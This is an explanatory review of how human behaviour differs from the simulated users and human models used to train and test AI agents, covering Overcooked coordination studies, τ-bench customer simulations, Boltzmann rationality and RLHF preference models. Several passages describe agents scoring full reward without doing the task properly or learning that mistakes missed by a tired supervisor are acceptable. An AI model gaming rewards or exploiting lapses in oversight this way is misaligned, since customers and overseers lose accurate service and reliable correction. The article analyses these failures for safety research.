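# Testing AI agents with real people: how human behaviour departs from the models used in training, and what follows for safety

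## What does it mean to test an agent with real people?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions or replies. Many agents do this alongside a person, such as when they play on the same team, answer a customer, advise a patient or share control of a vehicle. Developers usually train and test these agents with a program that imitates the person, because people are slow and cost money. Testing an agent with real people means replacing that program with people.

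Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, present two conversations in which a customer-service agent handles the return of an air purifier. The language model GPT-4o plays the customer in the first, and a person does in the second. GPT-4o opens with a greeting, gives a name and ZIP code in a full sentence as soon as the agent asks, and adds that it has no order number. The agent finds the order at once. GPT-4o then confirms the item, the order and the refund method in a single message, and the conversation takes three turns. The person answers the same question with only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent's lookup fails, the agent asks again, and the person sends a user ID. When the agent asks which order contains the purifier, the person replies "I am not sure". This conversation takes eight turns. Zhou and colleagues picked the pair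 to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often people and language models differ in this way, but it does show that a test can leave out much of the work of serving a customer when a language model plays the customer.

### The basic vocabulary

Several of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the *reward*. An agent's *policy* is the rule that takes a situation as input and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

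For example, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. At every time step, each cook moves in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. Three onions in a pot become a soup, and each soup that either cook delivers earns both of them 20 points, so the game is cooperative.

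Customer service needs a different reward. In *τ-bench*, a set of retail and airline tasks with automatic scoring, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) multiply two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the company's database ends up in exactly the state that the task's designers specified. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed. A reward of 1 does not guarantee good service. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the company's rules, and still score 1. (They call the document that holds those rules the "policy", a sense of the word unrelated to the one above. "Rulebook" avoids the confusion.)

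A *human model* is any description of how a person will act that an agent trains on, plans with or faces in a test. It may be an assumption that the person plays perfectly, a formula that gives better options a higher probability, or a neural network fitted to recorded play. Two kinds of human model often replace people in tests. A *human proxy* is a program that has learned from recordings of people doing the task. A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play the person who talks to the agent. It may never have seen a record of anyone doing the task, and relies on a written brief and its general training. A simulated user may also grade the agent afterwards; Zhou and colleagues note that developers use such models for both jobs.

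### A ladder of tests

The possible tests can be ordered by how close they are to real use. Closer tests are usually more expensive, and the claim that a good result can support changes at each level.

**The agent with a copy of itself.** Carroll and colleagues trained some of their cooks by *self-play*, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself, and measured how much reward two copies collected in 400 time steps. This test needs only computing time, so a developer can repeat it thousands of times. A high score supports the claim that the agent can do its share when its partner has the same habits. If both copies always circle the kitchen clockwise, they will never collide, and the score doesn't measure how well the agent works with a partner who walks the other way.

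**The agent with a human proxy.** The same researchers recorded pairs of people playing together, roughly 16 games for each of five kitchens, and randomly divided the recordings into two sets. They used one set to train a model for the agent to practise with, and the other to train the proxy, which the agent played with only in the test. Both models were trained by *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning of a policy that copies the actions people took in recorded situations. Most of the effort goes into collecting the recordings; after that, testing takes about as little effort as self-play.

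A good score here is evidence that the agent plays well with partners who behave as the recorded people did. Carroll and colleagues discarded very poor games, roughly those in which two players together earned less than one could have earned alone. They also made the proxy take a random action when it had been stuck in one spot for three time steps. Unlike a person, the proxy does not learn during a game. The score is therefore evidence about reasonably competent partners who do not adapt to the agent.

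**The agent with a simulated user.** Conversation is harder to copy from recordings, because what a customer says next depends on what the agent has just said. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, using a short brief that the agent cannot see. One brief describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions, and who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". In 2024, a retail conversation cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user. According to Zhou and colleagues, the developer learns that the agent can handle that simulator's choices about when to share information and how to react to mistakes. Repeating the test with other simulators guards against a result that depends on one model, but it still doesn't show how the agent would perform with real people.

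The scoring method narrows the claim further. The reward depends on the database ending in a single correct state, so Yao and colleagues rewrote each brief until they were satisfied that it allowed only one outcome. This makes automatic scoring possible, but it also removes some of the vagueness of real customers' requests.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the retail tasks of τ-bench but replaced the simulated customer with people, most of them recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant read the instructions for four tasks, drawn at random from a pool of 18, and typed messages to the agent until it had dealt with the requests. The researchers expected this to take 35 to 40 minutes.

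Testing with real people takes far more money and time. In *ChatBench*, a study of people answering exam questions with a chatbot, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid each participant $5.00 plus $0.10 per correct answer, so base pay for the 650 people in their main study would come to $3,250. Time may be a bigger problem than money. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that large studies of whether a model helps people do harm can take months to plan, run and analyse, while developers keep releasing new models. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed researchers in AI safety and ethics. The main obstacles they reported to research with people were time, funding and access to participants.

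In return, the developer can say whether the agent works with people like these participants on tasks like these. But the participants are still playing a part. Someone who returns an air purifier in such a study has never owned it and loses nothing if the refund goes wrong. Even the person who said "I am not sure" in the conversation above was following a script and had no purchase to remember. ChatBench pays a bonus for correct answers to try to supply the motive that an assigned task lacks.

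**The agent with people in their own work.** In a *field study*, people use the system in their own work or life, on tasks that matter to them. A retailer could, for example, send a random half of its incoming return requests to the agent and the other half to its staff, then compare wrong refunds, repeat calls and complaints after three months. Such a study needs an organisation's cooperation, takes a long time, and exposes real customers to the agent's mistakes. It is the only test on the ladder that observes the agent in the conditions the developer ultimately cares about, though the result still comes from one retailer, its customers and one version of the agent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments on what access to AI does for people, lists short artificial tasks among the threats to generalising from a study.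 Using real work removes that threat but leaves others in the framework, such as a model that changes halfway through or members of the comparison group who use a chatbot anyway.

### The agent alone, the person with the agent, and the person without it

A test score may measure one of three things: what the agent does alone, what a person and the agent achieve together, or what the person would have achieved without the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring all three. Chang and colleagues did so using the same 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. They gave the model the full text of each question to measure its performance alone. For the joint measure, they showed the question to a person, who then chatted with the model however they liked. They also collected answers from people working without the model.

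Two ratios connect the three quantities. Write H for the person's score alone, AI for the agent's score alone and HAI for their score together. Vaccaro and colleagues define

- uplift: U = HAI / H
- synergy: S = HAI / max(H, AI)

They propose the first as a measure of how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm, but it can be calculated the same way for useful work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person answers 40 questions in 100 correctly, the agent 80, and the two together 60. Then U is 60/40, or 1.5, and S is 60/80, or 0.75. The agent helps the person considerably, but the pair does worse than the agent alone. Neither the agent's score nor the pair's score would show both facts by itself. The ratios should also be reported with the raw scores, because a rise from 1 to 5 and a rise from 20 to 100 both give an uplift of 5. If H, the person's score alone, is zero, U has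 no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has given someone a new capability.

For some tasks, an agent's performance on its own is not well defined. A customer-service agent, for example, has nothing to do until a customer speaks. In practice, evaluators tend to use its score with a simulated user instead, and readers can easily mistake that score for the agent's own ability, although it also depends on an assumption about the customer.

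Nobody can observe how a person using the agent would have done without it. Comparing the same workers before and after they receive the agent can mislead, since they may have gained experience in the meantime or the firm may have changed something else. Comparing workers who use the agent with those who don't can also mislead, because the keener or more skilled ones may have taken it up first. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the general point that AI use and better performance can occur together in an organisation without one having caused the other. Researchers therefore use a *control group*, which works without the agent. They decide at random who gets the agent, so that the two groups differ only by chance in skill, motivation and everything else, and they use the control group's average to estimate how the others would have done without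 it.

The control group should have the tools people ordinarily use, such as a search engine and documentation. Otherwise the comparison will overstate how much the agent helps. People can also serve as their own controls. In one version of ChatBench, participants answered each question alone before consulting the model, which gave scores with and without the model for the same person and question. But Chang and colleagues suspected that answering alone first might change how people use the model, so they let other participants use it from the start and compared their answers with the unaided answers of different people.

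A claim about an agent's effect also needs to specify what "without the agent" means. A shop's customer might otherwise use a telephone line with trained staff or a clumsy web form, and the agent could look harmful compared with the staff but helpful compared with the form. The framework for randomised trials therefore offers a template for claims that covers the population and task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that does not fit the template typically goes beyond its evidence.

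### Why the gap bears on safety

An agent *expects* something of a person if its choice of action is a good one only if the person does that thing. In a strictly competitive game, a wrong expectation can be harmless. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent plans for its opponent's strongest reply and counts on 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In their cooperative example, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points to both players, which requires the person to make the matching move. The person makes the other move, and both get 1, the worst result available.

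The same thing can happen in the kitchen. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best plan would be for the person to turn round and add the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the person is naturally about to pick up a plate. An agent that expects perfect play also goes for a plate, so nobody adds the onion. This loses a few seconds of a game, but an agent driving a car makes the same kind of error if it relies on a pedestrian to stop.

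A test that uses a stand-in for people can miss such an error entirely. Training against a human model selects the behaviour that scores highest when people act as the model predicts. The test then measures how that behaviour scores when people act as the stand-in does. If the model and the stand-in are alike, the test will roughly confirm what training predicted, however much both differ from real people. In the cooperative game, if the model and the stand-in always make the matching move, training predicts 8 points and the test finds 8. If real people make that move only half the time, the true average is (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5.

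Keeping separate data for the test, as Carroll and colleagues did, is a partial remedy. It shows whether the agent has merely adjusted to the particular players it practised with, but it does not expose faults shared by the training model and the proxy used in the test. Both models were made with the same method from the same kind of recordings, and neither learns during play. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their training model is in all likelihood closer to the proxy than to a real human.

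Conversational agents run the same risk when developers both train and test them on simulated users. Simulated customers might read every summary the agent sends and object whenever it names the wrong order. An agent trained with them could earn full reward without ever checking the order itself, and a test with equally attentive simulated customers would not reveal the problem. A real customer in a hurry might type "yes" without reading the summary, and the agent would then cancel the wrong order.

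## What do training methods assume about how people behave?

Every method of training an agent to work with people assumes something about what those people will do. Designers sometimes write the assumption down as a formula, but often it is implicit in the training setup, as when an agent practises only with simulated customers who read every summary. An agent may use the assumption to predict what a person will do next, or to infer what the person wants from what they did. An error in the assumption can be harmless in one use but harmful in the other.

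### A partner who plays like the agent

Self-play assumes a partner with the agent's own skills and habits, while joint planning assumes a partner who plays perfectly. Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner for their kitchen game that computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carries out the first step of the agent's part, looks at what the partner did and then plans again. Replanning lets the agent recover from a surprise, but each new plan still assumes perfect play, however often the partner has departed from it. Much of the reward the planner lost with the human proxy seemed to come from assuming optimal movement, when recorded people moved far more slowly.

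Agents that train together can also settle on signals that outsiders don't understand. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players exchange hints about their cards. Agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning no person would guess at once.

Yet self-play has produced agents that perform impressively against human experts in Go and StarCraft without meeting a person in training. The explanation that Carroll and colleagues propose is that these games are competitive. Write u(a, h) for the agent's reward when it does a and the other player does h. In a zero-sum game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses, a cautious agent picks the action a with the largest value of

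min over h of u(a, h)

This minimum is a floor. An opponent who makes a mistake can only leave the agent's reward unchanged or raise it, which is why the agent in the competitive example counted on 3 points and got 7. When both players receive the same reward, an agent that expects a perfect partner picks the a with the largest value of

max over h of u(a, h)

A partner's mistake can only leave the reward at this maximum or lower it, and the agent chooses its action without considering how far the reward might fall. In the cooperative example, it fell from 8 to 1.

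Teams of people and AI agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues say this success doesn't necessarily count against the argument, because it may have come mostly from the agents' individual skill, with coordination contributing little.

### A partner who repeats the recordings

Behaviour cloning replaces the agent's copy of itself with a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues treated the cloned cook as part of the game's environment, so the agent could train by ordinary reinforcement learning, as if it were alone. It did best when it began in self-play and moved gradually to the cloned partner.

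This setup assumes that a person's next action depends only on the current situation. The cloned cook received 64 numbers describing details such as the nearest onion, the state of the pots and the other player's position, and none of them described earlier events. A person who has bumped into the agent twice at the same corner may well wait the third time, but the cloned cook is as likely to walk into the agent as before. An agent that trains with the cloned cook therefore cannot learn to take advantage of a partner who adapts.

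Cloning also assumes that people will treat the agent as they treated the human partners in the recordings. An agent with an unusual style will create situations that the recordings barely cover, and the model's predictions there are little better than guesses. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that works only because the model is wrong. As one remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest repeatedly recording people with the latest version of the agent and refitting the model. Even so, in their experiments, training with the crude cloned partner worked better than training with a copy of the agent.

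### A partner who usually picks the better option

Recordings are expensive, and a model fitted to one task may not carry over to another. If the designers know what the person is trying to achieve, they can use a formula instead. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which economists and psychologists know as the Luce-Shepard choice rule:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always chooses the best one. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × the difference in Q), so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

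An agent's best choice can depend on β, as an invented example shows. The agent can work alone for a guaranteed reward of 6, or start a joint plan that gives 8 if the person cooperates and 1 if not. The person receives the same reward as the agent. If the person cooperates with probability p, the joint plan's average reward is 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p, which is more than 6 only if p is above 5/7, about 71%. Once the plan has begun, the person's two options differ in value by 7, so a Boltzmann-rational person cooperates with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−7β)).

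| Person | Chance of cooperating | Average reward from the joint plan | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 97% | 7.8 | Joint plan |
| β = 0.1 | 67% | 5.7 | Work alone |
| β = 0 | 50% | 4.5 | Work alone |
| Habit that fits no β of zero or more | 40% | 3.8 | Work alone |

The person with the habit cooperates less often than someone choosing at random. The formula can't produce this when β is zero or more, because it then makes the better option at least as likely as the worse one. An agent that assumes β = 0.5 will start the joint plan expecting 7.8 but will average 3.8, when it could have had 6. A negative β would reproduce the 40%, but it would describe someone who leans towards the worse option in every decision, not someone with one awkward habit.

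Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, observes that simple algorithms often overestimate how rational people are in collaboration. Lerner replaces the single β with a function β(s) that varies with the situation. This can describe a cook who is careful at the stove and careless with plates, but it can describe the 40% habit only if β(s) can fall below zero.

### Habits and random mistakes

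The Boltzmann model also treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days running. If the reward is known and fixed, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it assumes that a person's action depends only on the current situation and not on what they did before.

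Their alternative applies the same exponential rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Because a policy covers every situation, each observed action is evidence about later ones. The agent starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the policies that would have produced the observed actions. After four days on route A, the model predicts route A.

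Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing the kitchen game with each other. In all three kitchens they examined, the Boltzmann model predicted a player's next action no better than random guessing. The distribution over policies predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although it had used no recordings from those kitchens beforehand and had less than three minutes of play in which to adapt. This is good evidence that people's mistakes in the game are consistent. The evidence that agents can benefit from knowing this is weaker, because Laidlaw and Dragan tested collaboration only with a behaviour-cloned proxy for a person. Agents trained with the distribution over policies worked better with this proxy than agents trained with the Boltzmann model, but giving them a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, possibly because agents with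 memory are hard to train.

The invented example shows how much such a memory could help. Suppose that 40 people in 100 always cooperate and the other 60 never do. An agent that treats every choice as an independent 40% chance of cooperation should always work alone, for 6 points a round. An agent that treats people as consistent can try the joint plan once, for an average of 3.8 points, and then continue it only with those who cooperated, working alone with the rest. Each later round averages 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6, or 6.8 points. Compared with always working alone, the agent loses 2.2 points in the trial and gains 0.8 in each later round, so it is ahead after three later rounds.

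Consistent mistakes cause a different problem when the reward is unknown and the agent is trying to learn what the person wants. An agent using a Boltzmann model will then tend to infer from four days on route A that the person likes it. A navigation agent might keep recommending route A to someone who never noticed route B. Laidlaw and Dragan conclude more generally that a model unable to explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot be used to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

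### What a preference between two clips reflects

Developers often avoid this kind of inference by asking people directly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two outputs or two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the reward function that makes their answers most probable. This also requires a human model, since the algorithm needs to know how a reward turns into an answer. Most methods assume that people compare the summed reward, R, within each clip:

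P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(R₁ − R₂), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip stops just before a speeding car crashes into a brick wall. In the second, a car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. Summed reward favours the first clip, because the only penalty in either clip is for the scrape.

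Their rival model uses *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where V is the most reward anyone could collect from that point on. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then logistic(regret₂ − regret₁). Take a task that costs 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal, and two clips that both start four steps away. In one the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regrets are −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first clip.

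To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game, including its rewards, and asked them to compare clips of a van driving through it. After removing participants who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction error (cross-entropy), where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69. The summed reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 54% and 57%. Regret described people's preferences better, but neither model came close to predicting individual answers.

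With about 180 preferences or more, the regret and summed-reward models both led the agent to drive near-optimally every time. With 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. The test gave the summed-reward model an advantage, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model led to driving that was worse than random.

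Summed reward has another weakness that more data cannot fix. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But if a penalty of 1 point per step becomes a gain of 1 point per step, the best strategy is never to reach the goal, even though people's answers fit both reward functions equally well. Developers can avoid the problem by making every attempt at a task last the same number of steps, or by using regret, which is affected by the change.

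In practice, people's preferences may well reflect regret while the algorithm assumes they reflect summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mismatch. The algorithm in effect learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that number as a reward. If it learned the numbers exactly, little would go wrong, because the best action would score 0 and every other action less, so an agent seeking the highest total would still act well. A constant error in the numbers could still reverse the goal, as described above.

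The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people recognise good decisions, so it will fit worse where raters lack expertise. The dispute matters less for most language models, because their raters usually compare single responses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the differences between the preference models largely disappear for such comparisons, but they expect the distinction to matter again when people judge longer sequences of decisions.

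Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, changing how people answer to fit the algorithm's model. When participants could see each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen, their answers moved towards the model based on that quantity. Designers can show these numbers only if they already know the reward, so the next experiment taught people, ten in each group, to work out the quantity themselves. Their answers again moved towards the intended model. Teaching people to use regret led to better learned rewards, but teaching them to use summed reward led to comparatively poor ones, even though their answers fitted the assumed model more closely.

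The effect of training also only partly carried over to a different game. Participants learned a method in the delivery game and then judged clips from a game about a spaceship. Those who had learned to judge by summed reward still did so, but those who had learned to judge by regret fitted the regret model no better than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question helped for some models in some settings. These interventions may improve the data from paid raters, but a developer cannot train every customer or pedestrian to behave as the agent's model predicts.

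### When silence counts as approval

Other agents learn from a supervisor who can step in, such as a safety driver who can take the wheel or a customer who can cancel a purchase before it goes through. Because interventions are rare, developers may also train the agent on the stretches without them, treating every action the supervisor let pass as approved. This assumes that the supervisor was watching, recognised any mistake, had time to react and thought it worth the trouble.

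Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of an agent's actions are bad, and that the supervisor stops 90% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Among the actions that pass, the share of bad ones is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1%. If the supervisor is tired and stops only 30% of the bad ones, the share is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%. An agent that assumes the supervisor is attentive will underestimate its rate of undetected mistakes by a factor of more than six. The mistakes that pass will also tend to be the ones that are hard to see or happen too fast to stop, and the agent will learn that these are acceptable.

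A designer could instead treat the supervisor's detection rate as unknown. A theoretical result in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) helps to show when this would work. When people's feedback depends on what they believe the agent did, rather than what it did, an algorithm can still recover what they value if its model of their beliefs is broad enough to include the true one and complete, meaning that the feedback leaves no ambiguity about what they value. The model does not have to be exact. A way to specify such a model for real people has been proposed but not yet tested in experiments.

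The two conditions conflict in the supervisor's case. Treating the detection rate as unknown allows for both an attentive and a tired supervisor, but the designer can't tell from silence alone whether the agent makes few mistakes or the supervisor misses many. The designer needs other evidence, such as a careful review of a random sample of the actions the supervisor didn't object to.

### How wrong can the model be?

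No model of people is exact, so it matters how quickly the damage grows with the model's error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when an agent infers a reward from a person's behaviour, a very small difference between the assumed policy and the person's real one can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The proof covers continuous actions, such as steering angles, and places the difference where it does the most damage. There is no reason to expect real people's mistakes to fall there, but nothing guarantees that they won't.

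Inferring reward from behaviour is fragile where behaviour hardly responds to reward, because many different rewards would then produce almost the same actions. For a choice between two options, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 implies that the difference in value equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of choosing the better option. The inferred difference is 4.6 if p is 99% and 6.9 if p is 99.9%, so a change of less than one percentage point raises it by half. Near 50%, the same change in p would move it by only about 0.04.

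Hong and colleagues also found a condition that prevents small errors in the human model from causing large errors in the inferred reward. The policy must be *strongly log-concave* in the reward's parameters, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere as those parameters change. The error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the error in the human model, so improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. Their experiments, which included a policy cloned from ten people, supported the theory. A designer would still have to check that the condition holds for their task.

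A wrong β does no harm in preference learning, because it scales every inferred reward by the same factor and the best policy stays the same. In the joint plan, however, the agent uses β to decide whether to rely on the person, and it loses almost 1.5 points a round if it assumes β = 0.5 for a person whose true β is just above 0.

Prediction errors also do less harm when the agent has only a single decision to make. An agent that fitted the best non-negative β to the person with the 40% habit would choose β = 0 and predict 50%. That is ten percentage points too high, but the agent would still correctly work alone, as it would with any prediction below 71%. If the person really cooperated 65% of the time and the agent predicted 75%, it would wrongly choose the joint plan but lose only 0.45 points. With these payoffs, the loss can never exceed 7 times the error in the predicted probability.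 A crude model is therefore good enough here if it is roughly right about the choice the agent relies on. To check this, the designer needs to observe people responding to the agent itself, because recordings of people with other partners may not include that choice.

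## Do agents trained without people work well with people?

Agents trained only with copies of themselves usually do badly with people. But an agent can learn to play well with people without training with a person or a model of one, if its training partners are varied enough. Most of the evidence comes from Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of *Overcooked*. It has become a standard test of *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with a new partner without practising together first.

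### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, and most later studies use some of them or close variants. Each kitchen challenges the pair in a different way.

| Kitchen | Arrangement | What the cooks must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | How to keep out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Separate rooms, one with ingredients near the pots, the other with the delivery point near them | Who should do which job |
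| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Separate rooms, one with the ingredients and plates, the other with the pots and the delivery point | What to hand over, and when |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter | Whether to carry onions round or pass them across |

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained in three ways. Some trained by self-play. Others trained in a population, where agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The rest trained with a cloned model of a person. All the agents then played with the human proxy.

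The self-play and population agents earned high rewards when paired with agents like themselves, but when paired with the proxy they struggled to match even a program that only imitates people. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy, and came closer to the reward of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

A slightly wrong human model could still make an agent perform badly. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that chose its moves by predicting its partner's. The planner did well when it used the proxy's exact policy for its predictions, but it got stuck in loops when it used the cloned model, even though the clone and the proxy came from the same kind of recordings.

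### A smaller advantage with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Rewards differed significantly between agent types (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), with about six and a half times as much variation as chance alone would typically produce. The clone-trained agent earned more than the other two, and in some kitchens it did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

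But its lead was smaller than with the proxy. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of its rivals in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents carrying a soup always took the same path to the delivery point, even when a person stood in the way. Unlike the proxy, people could learn to keep that path clear. Such learning helped the self-play agents most, because they had the most awkward habits.

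The cloned model also predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the proxy. Its predictions of people were especially poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the agent had learned to rely on things that people didn't do there.

Carroll and colleagues watched the games to see what went wrong. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and would stand waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population agents usually kept to one direction for each part of the job. When a person came the other way, the two collided until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It took the shortest path when fetching a soup, even if someone was in the way, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

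### Practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether a varied set of artificial partners could replace the cloned model. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they can settle on different habits.
2. Save three copies of each agent: one from the start of training, when it acts at random, one from when it reaches half its final reward, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners.
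3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96. Only the new agent learns.

Write J(π, πᵢ) for the average reward when policy π plays with partner i. The new agent's training then searches for the π with the largest value of

(1/96) × Σ J(π, πᵢ)

Suppose that half the partners walk clockwise round the ring and half walk anticlockwise. An agent that always walks clockwise will collide with the anticlockwise half, so it can raise its average score by watching which way its partner goes and following. The partners never change, so the agent cannot rely on them to adapt to it. The less skilled copies give it practice with partners who are slow or make mistakes.

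Strouse and colleagues trained versions of the agent with different sets of partners to find out which kind of variety mattered. They then counted the soups each version delivered with a human proxy and with a partner that acted at random.

| Practice partners | Soups with the human proxy | Soups with a random partner |
|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Three skill levels, varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |
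| Fully trained only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Leaving out the less skilled copies cut deliveries with the proxy by more than half. Variety in skill also seems to matter more than the number of partners. A pool built from four agents, each saved at three skill levels, led to 8.4 deliveries, compared with 4.7 for a pool of 32 fully trained agents.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups overall (p < 0.001 for each comparison) and did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen. People also preferred this agent to each of the others, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant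 (p = 0.047).

The recorded games confirm what Carroll and colleagues had seen. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its favourite pot about 55% of the time, much as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also spent more of its time moving than the others did in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests it got stuck less often. One participant complained that some partners would "get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

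This was a strong result for training without human data, but the human clone used to train the rival agent was fitted to little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 time steps in each kitchen, about a third as much play as Carroll and colleagues had, and used only half of those recordings to train the clone. The study therefore shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with one clone fitted to a few games, though an agent trained with a better human model might have done better.

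### Choosing more useful partners

Researchers now use Fictitious Co-Play mainly as a baseline for newer methods. It requires designers to assemble the training partners in advance, and Strouse and colleagues warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners. The methods below try to make artificial partners more useful, and all train without recordings of people.

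One approach is to generate new partners for the agent to train with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds on GAMMA, an earlier method that trains a neural network on games between artificial agents. The network turns a list of numbers into a partner's behaviour, so new numbers produce new partners, including blends of the original ones. GAMMA picks the numbers at random, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues trained a second program, an *adversary*, to choose numbers that produce partners the agent plays badly with.

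An adversary that simply minimised the team's score would choose useless partners. When the researchers tried this, it fixed on partners with low rewards, including one that stood still in a corner. They therefore had it maximise

regret = J(partner, partner) − J(partner, agent)

Regret here means how much more a partner earns with a copy of itself than with the agent. If a partner earns 200 with its copy and 80 with the agent, the regret is 120, and the agent could do better. A partner that stands still earns nothing with its copy, so its regret can't be above zero and the adversary has no reason to choose it. The adversary also can't teach partners to sabotage the game, because it can only choose among behaviours the network has already learned from cooperative play.

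Chaudhary and colleagues tested six agents with 40 people in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, their agent's score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's, possibly because both were close to the best achievable. In the harder kitchen, where the cooks can make either onion or tomato soup, their agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method.

An agent can also try to work out what kind of partner it has. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that sorts the behaviour of artificial partners into a small number of types and learns a response to each. During a game, every type yields a prediction of the partner's next action. The agent compares these predictions with what the partner does and updates a weight w for each type:

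w ← w × exp(−η × loss), where loss = −log(probability that the type gave to the action)

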